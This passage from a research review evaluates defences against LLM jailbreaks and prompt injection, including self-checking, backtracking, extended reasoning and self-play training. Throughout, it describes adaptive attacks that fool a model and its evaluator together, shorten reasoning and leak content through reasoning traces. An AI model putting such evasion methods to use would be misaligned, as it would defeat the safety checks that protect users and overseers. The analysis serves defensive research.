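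The 0% result is also lower than the 11% for suffixes optimised without knowledge of RA-LLM. An informed attacker can always use those suffixes, so the true ASR for those requests is at least 11%.

### Whether a twentyfold cost is protection

The strongest of the three attacks would have included the thinned copies in GCG's objective. The developers didn't run it because each step would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Instead, they tried a version that needed less compute, which deleted a new random 30% of the tokens at each step and optimised the rest. The loss stayed near its starting value.

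Athalye and colleagues attack randomised defences by averaging over many random draws, whereas this version of the attack used one draw per step. GCG keeps whichever candidate has the lowest loss, but a candidate that looks best under one set of deletions may do badly under the next. Averaging over 20 sets would cut this noise by a factor of about 4.5. The single-draw attack takes less compute, but it failed because of the noise that averaging is meant to reduce.

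The full attack on RA-LLM would take too little computation for Nasr and colleagues to consider the defence secure. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes one hour on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, as roughly four times the computation of a standard GCG run on models of up to eight billion parameters. At that rate, the full attack would take about five hours per request, and 21 such processors could attack a hundred requests in a day.

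The extra compute still favours the defender in one respect, because RA-LLM adds perhaps a fifth to the compute needed for an answer but multiplies the compute needed for a gradient attack by 20. That would deter some attackers, particularly if they need a new suffix for every request. It would matter much less if one suffix worked on many requests, or if the attacker used a search that only needs outputs. Such a search runs RA-LLM once per query and avoids the twentyfold increase. Nobody has shown that the gradient attack would succeed, so the estimate indicates how much compute a proper test would need but is little guide to its result.

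### Grading a request before answering it

SelfGrader has the model grade a request before answering it. By default, the same model does both jobs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, show it the request in two separate prompts, one asking how malicious the request is and the other how benign, on scales from 0 to 100. SelfGrader ignores the number the model would write and averages the 20 or so most probable numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If m is the average for maliciousness and b the average for benignness, the combined score is

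s = ½m + ½(100 − b)

and SelfGrader blocks the request if s is above 50. A request with m = 70 and b = 40 scores 65, for example, so the model never gets to answer it.

SelfGrader was tested on Llama 3 8B against three attacks that revise their prompts in response to feedback. TAP's attack success rate fell from 14% without a defence to 6% with SelfGrader. The rate for LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates prompts over as many as 200 queries, fell from 49% to 2%, and the rate for X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over several turns of conversation, fell from 91% to 0%.

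It is unclear how far these attacks adapted to SelfGrader. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe feedback from both the target model and the guard when they report the results, but only from the target model when they list the attack settings. If the list is right, the attackers were looking for prompts that work on Llama, and SelfGrader only had to recognise those prompts.

Another attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues did target the guard, using random search to look for a suffix that would make it output the token "0". They appended this suffix to 1,000 existing handwritten jailbreaks, and none got through. But SelfGrader had already blocked 98.7% of the same prompts without the suffix, and only 7.8% of them worked on unprotected Llama.

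The search also had a poor objective. A grade of 0 means "completely safe" on the maliciousness scale and "extremely dangerous" on the benignness scale. A suffix that makes 0 more likely on both scales lowers m and b together, and the two changes cancel out in the score. An attacker who knew the formula would minimise s itself while also searching for a harmful answer, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such attack.

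As with RAIN, the result depends on how well the model judges. On Vicuna 13B, SelfGrader cut the ASR of the handwritten jailbreaks only from 47.4% to 25.1%. It had to use a coarser scale on Vicuna, whose vocabulary has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9. But with ten grades on Llama 3, the ASR was just 0.3%, so the coarse scale doesn't explain most of the difference.

### Attacking the model and its evaluator together

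An attacker facing a self-check needs one input that gets past both the model and the check. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, searched for such inputs. Their defence uses a model to check the user's request, the generated answer or both, and refuses if the model classifies the text as harmful. They used 100 requests from AdvBench and counted any answer without refusal phrases as a successful attack.

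The table shows results for Vicuna 7B as both generator and evaluator. For attacks on both roles, the table gives the attack that worked best against the complete system.

| What the evaluator read | Attack on the generator only: ASR without and with the evaluator | Attack on both: ASR without and with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 95% and 0% | 61% and 59% |
| Answer | 95% and 0% | 67% and 67% |
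| Request and answer | 95% and 3% | 57% and 49% |

The evaluator looked almost perfect against ordinary GCG suffixes. When the attack also targeted the evaluator, the evaluator caught very few of the harmful answers, and it caught none when it read only the answer. This setup was supposed to keep the attacker's text away from the evaluator, but the attack made the generator include text in its answer that misled the evaluator.

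Brown and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation still leaves the system safer than no defence, since 67% is lower than 95%. The figures support that for these attacks, but the evaluator's verdicts contributed nothing to the fall to 67%. The attack became weaker against the generator because the same input now had to attack both the generator and the evaluator, and a longer search might recover some of that lost strength. Brown and colleagues say that stronger attacks are possible and that they intended theirs as a baseline.

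They describe the attacker as having only query access to the complete system, but they made the suffixes for open evaluators with GCG, which needs the evaluator's gradients. The results therefore apply most directly to an attacker who can obtain the evaluator or a close copy. This is easy when a developer has a public model check its own outputs.

Brown and colleagues' test of harmless requests raises a doubt about the near-perfect results in the simpler test. Vicuna wrongly flagged 2% of plain harmless requests, but 91% when the meaningless text that GCG starts from was added, and 100% when a finished suffix was added. The evaluator therefore seems to react to strange text as well as to harmful content, so some of its success against GCG may come from noticing gibberish, which would not help against an attack written in normal language.

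GPT-4, a stronger evaluator, did better. When it read the request and Vicuna's answer, the three versions of the attack that combined both aims in one suffix had ASRs of 1%, 1% and 10%. These suffixes were optimised to fool Vicuna as the evaluator, so the results suggest that a different model may not share Vicuna's mistakes, but they don't show how well GPT-4 would resist an attack made for it.

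### Training a model to take text back

RAIN backtracks when its search finds something harmful. Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to backtrack on their own. When the model detects that it has begun an unsafe answer, it writes a special reset marker and starts again, and the user sees only the text after the marker. The training used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for DPO. The baseline models were trained on the same data but did not learn to reset, and neither they nor the backtracking models were trained on attacks.

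The adaptive attacker had the model's weights and knew about the marker, but couldn't write it in the prompt or directly change its probability. These limits fit an open model that a company runs as a service, since anyone running the model privately could disable resets. The attack added a penalty to GCG's objective wherever the chance of a reset exceeded about 0.7%. As the model wrote more of the harmful answer, the attack extended its target to cover the new text. The attack ran for up to an hour per request on an H100.

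| Model | Prefilling | AutoDAN | GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, baseline | 50.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma, backtracking | 11.6% | 60.0% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama, baseline | 85.0% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama, backtracking | 2.6% | 37.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% |

This is the best test in the group because the attack's objective included the defence, its budget was substantial, and the same search was run against the baseline. Backtracking cut the adaptive attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points on both models.

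AutoDAN, which was not modified for this defence, succeeded about twice as often as the adaptive attack on both backtracking models. An attacker can choose the best method available, so the fairest comparison uses the highest ASR in each row. By that measure, backtracking lowered the ASR from 85% to 37% on Llama, but only from 82% to 60% on Gemma.

AutoDAN seems to have succeeded against the two models in different ways. Gemma reset in only 23.5% of the attacks, so it usually failed to detect that its output was unsafe. Llama reset in 84.5%, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Only 15.5% of attacks on Llama produced no reset, so in at least 21.5% it reset and then gave a harmful answer anyway. The attacker's prompt and the unsafe draft both stay in the model's context after a reset.

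The adaptive attack ignored this route because it was designed on the assumption that the answer after a reset would always be safe. Zhang, Chi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a company could return a fixed refusal after any reset. On Llama, that change would have limited AutoDAN to 15.5%. It would help Gemma much less, because Gemma rarely reset under this attack.

Backtracking also helped when someone repeated a harmful request without using an attack. With ten randomly sampled answers per request, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer fell from 66% to 16% on Llama and from over 80% to 39% on Gemma. On these harmful requests, users waited an extra second on average for the first useful word. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) notes that starting again also discards a lot of acceptable text to correct a short passage if the unsafe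 part comes late in an answer.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider a request without a separate checking procedure. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning makes attacks fail. They increased the amount of reasoning in the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models without training on the attacks or telling the models what kind of attack to expect.

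Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the model read a web page containing hidden instructions. The attacks ranged from long lists of misleading examples to an attacking model that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. In many of these settings, the attack success rate approached zero as the amount of reasoning grew. It sometimes rose before falling, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

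Harmful requests, which matter most for jailbreaks, were the main exception. Zaremba and colleagues first combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks. More reasoning made the models clearly safer in this fixed-prompt test, even when scored on the worst tenth of the answers. When the researchers then let the attacking model write and revise its own prompts, it found a successful one within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

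They attribute this result to ambiguity rather than a failure of robustness. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for the same information as an educational question. The answer could then comply with OpenAI's policy but still count as a successful attack, because the judge compared it with the original harmful request. This explanation is plausible, so the test may overstate the danger. But longer reasoning about the rules won't prevent an answer to the reworded request if the rules allow one.

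Zaremba and colleagues also tested attackers with access to the model's internals, who optimised "soft tokens", arbitrary vectors fed into the model in place of words. With no limit on their size, a few soft tokens brought the ASR close to 100%. With a limit, more reasoning helped the model resist, but attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at the levels tested. Ordinary users can't submit such vectors, so this attack is mainly useful for estimating the worst case.

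Tests with human attackers give the clearest measure of how much effort a jailbreak takes. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had found 20 successful prompts per level. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but people still found jailbreaks at every level. The size of that increase is uncertain because there were only 20 successes per level.

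### Attacks on the reasoning itself

A defence that relies on long reasoning gives attackers a reason to make the model think less. Zaremba and colleagues took a prompt with this aim, which a human tester had found, and tested it together with 64 misleading examples. This attack worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that a company could monitor for unusually short reasoning. Under most of their other attacks, the models reasoned for about as long as usual.

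Longer reasoning can also reveal more. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When they judged only the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

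When judged on their reasoning text instead, the models got worse as they reasoned for longer. The share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B kept injected instructions out of its reasoning dropped from about 90% to below 20%. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%. The risk adds up over tokens as it does over repeated attempts. If each token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks vary along the text, but extending a visible passage can never reduce the number of revealing tokens in it.

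Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing if the model only mentions the instruction while reasoning, but one who wants dangerous information can read it in the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues used fixed prompts, and they expect attacks tailored to the reasoning to do more damage.

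Reasoning did not protect GPT-OSS-20B from the attacker trained against it, and the benefit of longer reasoning may depend on how robust a model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computation improved robustness more in models that were already more robust, and differences in model size did not explain this. It therefore recommends at least light training on attacked data before increasing the computation used for reasoning. If the hypothesis holds for jailbreaks, a self-check would help the least robust models least.

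### The comparison with image classifiers

In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested whether extra computation at inference improves robustness. The defences they examined adapt to each input, for instance by cleaning up the image or adjusting the network. Under careful attacks, none was significantly more robust than ordinary static defences, and some weakened the underlying classifier while using more computation.

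OpenAI's study had a more encouraging result for images, but on a much easier test. A version of o1 classified adversarial images more accurately when it reasoned for longer. Other researchers had made those images to fool Google's Bard, so they weren't optimised against o1. Accuracy also improved on the clean versions of the same images, which suggests that part of the gain came from better image recognition.

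Language models could have an advantage over these classifiers because a reasoning model can interpret a written rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case, whereas the classifiers only adjusted how they processed an image. The results on arithmetic and web pages suggest that this ability helps when the rule is clear. The image results are still a reason to attack the plain model and the complete system with equal effort, because a defence can make an attack harder to run without making the system safer.

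### When both looks fail together

For a system that produces a harmful answer only if two checks both fail, the probability of success for an attack is

P(first check fails) × P(second check fails, given that the first has failed)

A test with suffixes optimised only against the plain model can make the second factor, the share of harmful answers the check misses, look very small. When Vicuna checked the request and answer together, it missed only 3 of the 95 harmful answers from ordinary GCG. With the best joint attack, it missed 49 of 57 (86%), and when it read the answer alone, it missed all of them.

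Two checks by the same model are seldom independent, so the second adds less protection than an independent check would. Both use the same weights and often read the same attacker-controlled text, so an input that misleads one can mislead the other. When Llama gave harmful answers after a reset, for example, it had written both attempts with the same attack in its context. Both checks can also fail on ambiguous requests, because the model can reason correctly from its rules each time and still give information that the judge considers harmful.

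A second check helps more when the attacker struggles to pass both checks with one input. The joint attack on Vicuna became weaker against the generator, and the backtracking attack had to keep the chance of a reset low at every position as the answer grew. Changing the model's input can have a similar effect. RA-LLM forces the attacker to find a prompt that works under many random deletions, although nobody has yet run the attack that would show how hard this is. A clear rule also helps, because extra reasoning can then correct a mistake instead of repeating a judgement the attacker has already exploited.

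RAIN's verdict prompt includes both the request and the answer. The most similar of these tests also showed Vicuna 7B both, and the model missed 86% of the harmful answers. RAIN uses many verdicts instead of one, but the same suffix precedes them all. Vicuna 33B and newer models may judge attacked text much better, and the backtracking results show that training can make a model's check of its own output considerably harder to defeat.

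## Self-play: putting an attacker inside the training loop

UDASA, Staged-Competence, SIRL and the backtracking models all seemed to gain some resistance without seeing an attack in training. Other self-improvement methods train on attacks written by a language model, either the target model itself or a partner model. Both imitate the inner search of adversarial training, so they should protect better against an attacker who searches. Their low attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to interpret, however, because some were measured against the same attacker that took part in the training.

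### From the ideal objective to self-play

In its ideal form, adversarial training finds the strongest permitted attack on the current weights, trains the model to withstand it, and repeats the search whenever the weights change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, adapted this to preference training:

max over θ of E[ min over x′ in A(x) of ( r(x′, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

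Here θ is the model's weights, E is the average over requests x, and x′ is one of the permitted rewrites A(x). The model's own answer is y, the reward r is high for answers people would prefer, and KL measures how far the model π has moved from a reference copy π₀. The inner minimum is the search for the most damaging rewrite. It replaces the usual maximum because training now raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

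Nobody can carry out the inner step exactly because A contains too many prompts. Self-play replaces that step with a language model that learns to write better attacks during training. Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) samples eight rewrites of each request and trains the defender on the most effective one. This search is much smaller than GCG's, although a trained attacker's rewrites are better guesses than token swaps. The worst attack in A does at least as much damage as any the attacker finds, so the training loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The defender can bring the training loss close to zero while the worst-case loss barely changes.

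A weak attacker makes this gap large. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) first used an ordinary chat model with seven billion parameters to attack a model already hardened with Circuit Breakers. After a round of training, the chat model succeeded on only 8% of requests. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters reached 73% in the same role. If they had kept the chat model, the defender would have had few successful attacks to learn from but would still have looked safe in a test.

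Even a strong attacker may settle on a few tricks if it is rewarded only for success. In a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the attacks converged on two templates. Training the model on them raised the ASR of one unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. A fresh search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5% before training. Training against a defender that keeps changing can make attacks more varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained alongside the defender found attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those found by an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

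The judge can also have a blind spot. If it accepts a harmful answer as safe, the attacker earns nothing for the prompt and the defender earns a full reward for the answer, so training leaves the weakness in place or even reinforces it. Testing with the same judge can't reveal the problem. Wang, Qin and colleagues used the same two judge models to select training examples and to measure how often their attacker succeeded.

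### One model in both roles

In Safety Self-Play (SSP), which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, introduced, a single model plays both sides. Given a harmful goal, it writes a jailbreak and then answers that jailbreak as the defender. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

r_att = (score − 1) / 4

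r_def = (5 − score) / 4

A score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The two always add up to 1, so each role gains only what the other loses.

Training maximises the average of λ · r_att + r_def, where λ is the weight of the attacker's role. Since r_att is 1 − r_def, the sum for any one exchange is

λ + (1 − λ) · r_def

The sum of the two rewards is constant when λ is 1, so the model cannot raise it, but when λ is below 1 the model can raise it by writing weak attacks. The game therefore works only if training applies each reward only to the text the model wrote in that role, with r_att applied to the jailbreaks and r_def to the answers.

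Even then, both rewards act on the same weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that sharing weights entangles the two aims and makes the attacks weaker and less varied. In the extreme case, the attacker learns to refuse to write attacks. The paper trains two separate models instead. But when SSP's developers removed the shared model, the average ASR of six attacks on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.0% to 6.2%, which suggests that sharing helps. That is one implementation, and a better-tuned pair of models might do as well.

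SSP also stores its failures, both goals for which it wrote a poor jailbreak and jailbreaks that it answered badly. It chooses which to retry by an upper confidence bound, a rule that favours items that look valuable and items it has rarely tried, much like RAIN's selection score. An item's priority is

(1 − r) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

where r is its latest reward, n is the number of times SSP has replayed it, N is the number of stored items, and c controls the preference for rarely tried ones. Suppose, with invented values, that c is 0.5 and N is 100. A jailbreak that the defender still fails completely after eight replays has a priority of 1.36. A newly stored one with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of 1.82, so SSP tries it first. If three replays bring no improvement, its priority drops to 1.29 and the older failure goes ahead of it. SSP discards an item once its reward passes a threshold.

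Replay seems to matter less than the rest of the method. On Qwen, the average ASR fell from 77.7% for the original model to 5.1% without replay, 4.2% with replay but without the upper confidence bound, and 2.0% with the full method. On Mistral, dropping the upper confidence bound slightly improved resistance to three of the six attacks. Every version in this comparison included an attacker, so the results can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of ordinary refusal training. A more useful control would have trained on the same 5,000 harmful goals without an attacker.

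SSP reportedly cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna 7B from 91.2% to 8.8%, whereas UDASA left it at 61% on a model of the same name and size. But SSP's developers don't specify in the main text whether they ran each attack afresh on the trained models. If they replayed prompts made for the original models, the low rates come from a fixed-prompt test. Two of the paper's tables also give different ASRs for the same random-search attack on Vicuna, 5.1% and 10.1%. The training also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79.5% to 72.6%.

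SSP trained a capable attacker. In the attacking role, the model succeeded on 59% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5. Anyone who obtains the trained weights therefore gets both a safer model and a tool for writing jailbreaks.

### The side that trained last

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) show most clearly, in *SEAS*, what happens as both sides improve. They started with two copies of Llama 3 8B without the chat version's safety training, one as the attacker and the other as the target. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote prompts and a safety classifier labeled the target's answers safe or unsafe. They then used DPO to train the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked and the target to prefer its safe answers over its unsafe ones.

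Afterwards, they ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The numbers count completed rounds of training.

| Attacker | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

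The newest attacker still succeeded 74% of the time against the newest target, even though the target seems to become almost immune across the top row and its ASR on a fixed test set fell from 62.2% to 7.0%.

Much of the pattern depends on which side had trained against the other's current version. Target 1 trained on prompts from attacker 0, target 2 on prompts from attacker 1, and so on, and the ASR in those pairings was between 15% and 25%. Attacker 1 trained on its results against target 0, and attacker 2 on its results against target 1, and the ASR in those pairings was between 88% and 93%. Attacker 3 had never trained against target 3, so its 74% ASR against that target probably understates what one more round of attacker training would achieve.

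Wang, Qin and colleagues report results more favourable to the defender. They too used separate attacker and defender models, which they trained in turn. GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten published papers on jailbreaks. The attacker then revised its failed prompts for up to five rounds and trained on the prompts that succeeded. The defender trained to refuse those successful prompts, and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. The researchers ran the cycle twice and tested on 100 new goals, counting the attacker as successful on a goal if any of eight prompts worked.

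Training raised the attacker's success rate on the hardened starting model from 55% to 73%. After the defender's first round of training, the same attacker succeeded only 4% of the time. Retraining the attacker against the new defender raised the rate to 9%. After the defender's second round of training, the rate fell to 7%, which the paper's abstract compares with the 73%.

That 7% was measured against the attacker from training. The defender had trained on this attacker's successful prompts, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the final defender. The difference between 9% and 7% is only two goals out of 100, so the second cycle may not have helped against this attacker. The 9% is more informative because the attacker had trained against the defender it faced. The attacker had not simply become worse, since its success rate on another hardened model, which was not used in the training,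 rose from 39% to 60% over the same two cycles. It is unclear why this attacker failed to recover when the one in SEAS did. The defender's head start from Circuit Breakers may be part of the reason, and five rounds of revision may have been too few.

After one cycle, the defender stopped the training attacker on 96 of 100 goals, but a generic attack still succeeded on 96% of requests. This attack, Simple Adaptive Attack, combines a prompt template with random search. It succeeded on 100% of requests against the starting model and 38% after the second cycle.

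The scoring method may exaggerate this contrast. The 100% came from a rule that looks for refusal phrases, whereas a language-model judge found that the starting model resisted most of these attacks. Wang, Qin and colleagues mention that unreadable text in some answers confused one of their judges, and a refusal-phrase rule would count such text as a successful attack. Some of the fall from 100% to 38% could therefore come from the defender learning to refuse in recognisable words. Human labels for those answers would show how much harmful help the final model gives.

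### Writing a new rule after each breach

If the side that adapts last has the advantage, a developer could try to keep adapting after release. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) presents a system that does this without retraining. GPT-4o reviews each exchange, and when it finds a harmful answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a new blocking rule. Each rule blocks either requests that match a text pattern or requests close in meaning to the one that got through.

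Slater started with no rules and a version of Mistral 7B without safety training, then sent the 520 AdvBench requests through once, in order. The system let 237 through and blocked the other 283, writing 234 rules during the run. Its ASR was 45.6%, compared with 100% for the model alone. That average includes the early requests, when the system had few rules, and the rate later levelled off at about 30% to 40%. The near-duplicates in AdvBench probably helped, since a rule written after one request for bomb-making instructions should catch many of the others. The system blocked none of 520 harmless requests.

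The requests were plain and came in a fixed order, with no attacker rewording the blocked ones to get them through. An attacker who found a wording that worked would receive an answer before the system wrote a rule against it, because the review runs in the background to save time. The attacker would then need a new wording for the next breach. An adaptive test would mainly have to measure whether the rules generalise quickly enough to make new wordings hard to find.

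### Training with and without attacks

APL's experiments include the comparison that SSP's lack. Its attacker has no outside judge. Given a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ from a public dataset, it scores a rewritten request x′ by

log[ π(y⁻|x′) / π(y⁺|x′) ] − α · log[ π₀(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x′) ]

The first term is high when the rewrite makes the defender favour the bad answer, and the second subtracts part of the same effect on the reference model. Scoring rewrites this way avoids a judge's blind spots but creates a narrower one. Only the two given answers count, so a rewrite that draws out some other harmful answer may score badly.

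APL's developers trained three versions of Mistral 7B: one with plain DPO, one with rewrites from a fixed attacker, and one with rewrites from an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Requests reworded by another model | GCG, 500 steps | False refusals |
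|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.3% | 46.3% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| Plain DPO | 32.5% | 33.0% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| Trained attacker | 11.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

The fixed attacker added almost nothing to plain DPO, so the benefit came from an attacker that kept improving. Under GCG, the trained attacker lowered the ASR by a further 17.5 points. If the test used 80 requests, as the rounding of the figures suggests, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 2 to 33 points.

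However, the gain on plain requests was larger, at 21 points. The model may have become better at refusing harmful requests in general without becoming more resistant to optimised suffixes in particular. Some of the improvement also looks like indiscriminate caution, since false refusals doubled compared with the original model. On Llama 3 8B, which already refused most harmful requests, the whole method cut GCG's ASR only from 16.3% to 13.8%, a difference of about two requests in 80.

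*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison closer to pure self-alignment. One of its baselines is ThinkSafe, which trains a reasoning model on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself, with some steering towards refusal. In the paper's own method, AdvSafe, an attacking agent revises each harmful request until it breaks a strong teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher then explains the request's real aim, how the wording hid it and why to refuse. A smaller student model trains on 1,000 such explanations. The attacks don't change as the student learns, so AdvSafe is adversarial data generation rather than full self-play.

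Training a 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 examples reduced its average ASR across four fixed test suites from 66.7% to 31.3% with ThinkSafe and to 6.7% with AdvSafe. But AdvSafe also uses a much stronger teacher, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the attacks. Two of its control experiments help separate the causes. Training on the teacher's explanations with ordinary harmful requests instead of jailbreaks gave an average ASR of about 21%. Training on jailbreaks with plain refusals instead of explanations gave 62.6%, only slightly better than before training.

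Training on attacks therefore helped substantially when the student also learned why they were harmful, but hardly at all when it learned only to refuse them. Diao and colleagues found something similar in SEAS. After one round, DPO on safe and unsafe answers cut the ASR on their test set from 62.2% to 21.4%, while fine-tuning on the safe answers alone left it at 67.9%. Plain refusal training worked for Wang, Qin and colleagues, but they started from a model that other developers had already hardened.

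AdvSafe's results under optimised attacks are odd because models gave harmful answers less often under GCG than in the fixed suite, which apparently sent HarmBench's requests without any attack. GCG succeeded on 1.3% of HarmBench requests after AdvSafe and 4.0% after ThinkSafe, which would make the two methods nearly equal, but the rates in the fixed suite were 14.3% and 48.0%. For the untrained student, the rates were 29.8% under GCG and 79.8% in the fixed suite. An attack shouldn't do worse than the request it starts from, so either the GCG runs were ineffective or the two tests scored answers differently. The higher figures are safer to use because an attacker can always send the plain request.

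The strongest attack on AdvSafe came from its own agent. When Shen, Fu and colleagues aimed the agent at the student instead of the teacher, it succeeded on 18% of requests, down from 72.8% before training, and needed about nine turns on average, up from five. PAIR and a similar automated attack each succeeded on 1.3%.

### A defence trained on attacks and then searched for weaknesses

RETA, the defence proposed in the prompt-injection paper on task alignment, has faced a harder test than any of these methods. It protects agents that use tools. Training begins with an attacker that learns to beat the undefended model and, so that it doesn't repeat itself, gets extra reward for strategies not already covered by its earlier successes. The defender then trains on the successful attacks. Before each action, it has to reason about whether the material it has read contains an attempt to redirect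 it and whether the action follows from the user's task. It is rewarded for ignoring the injection, completing the task and reasoning soundly.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* then tested the trained defender with six searches that ran candidate attacks through the whole agent and revised them based on its behavior. The most successful, an evolutionary search based on the one by Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 7.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B, compared with 57.5% against the undefended model, and in 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across all six searches, the average success rate on Qwen was 2.9% against RETA and 12.5% against MetaSecAlign.

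Each model was tested on 40 cases, so the two worst results represent three successful attacks and two successful attacks. The 95% interval for three out of 40 is about 2% to 20%. The test was small, although the cases were difficult, chosen because the undefended models were vulnerable to them.

Control experiments on Qwen give the best evidence in this group that the choice of training attacks matters. When Qwen was trained only on old attack templates, the evolutionary search succeeded in 50% of cases. Training on attacks from RETA's attacker lowered that to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the combined rewards lowered it to 7.5%. The evidence for the variety bonus is weaker. With the bonus, the ASR of an unseen attack fell from 50% to 20% during training, but without it the ASR started at 20% and ended at 25%.

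RETA's attacker never faces the trained defender, so the method runs the inner search only against the defender's starting weights. An attack designed around the defence might also do better than the six searches, since none of them specifically targeted the model's reasoning. A good place to start might be the failures in which the model correctly described the injected instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

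The result is hard to apply to jailbreaks. An agent facing an injection can check every action against the user's task, which it trusts. In a jailbreak, the user's request is itself the attack, so the model has to judge it against a general idea of harm. An attacker can try to make that judgment harder.

### Which attacker produced which figure

The table sorts the results by attacker and gives the highest ASR reported above for each, except where marked. RETA's figures are for prompt injection, and the others are for harmful requests.

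| Method | Attacker from training | Fixed suite | Generic attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS | 74% | 7% | – | – |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 7% | 0% | 38% | – |
| SSP, on Qwen2.5 7B | – | 2% | 3%, if run afresh | – |
| Slater's rule-writing system | – | 46% | – | – |
| APL, on Mistral 7B | – | 16% | 41% | – |
| AdvSafe, on the 7B student | 18% | 14% | 1% | – |
| RETA, on Qwen3-4B | – | 3%, average | – | 7.5% |

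The attacker used in training can be hard or easy to defend against at test time. It was the hardest attacker in SEAS and AdvSafe because it had a fresh chance to write prompts for the model under test. It was easy in Lifelong Safety Alignment because the defender had just trained on its successful attacks. An attack success rate against a training partner therefore means little unless the developer also reports which side trained last. A generic attack is not a reliable substitute, since it was much stronger than the training attacker in one row of the table and much weaker in another.

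The methods' own developers ran every test in the table, including the searches against RETA. Outside attackers have already broken Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, which appear here as a starting point and a baseline. An outsider could begin testing a self-play method with the step that SEAS left out, which is to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it until the attacker's success rate stops rising. The outsider would then need to train the same attacker, with the same budget, against a control model that learned from the same harmful requests without any attacks. The difference between the two final success rates, or between the numbers of attempts needed to reach them, would measure how much robustness the attacker in the loop had added.

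## Whether training without attacks can protect against the worst case

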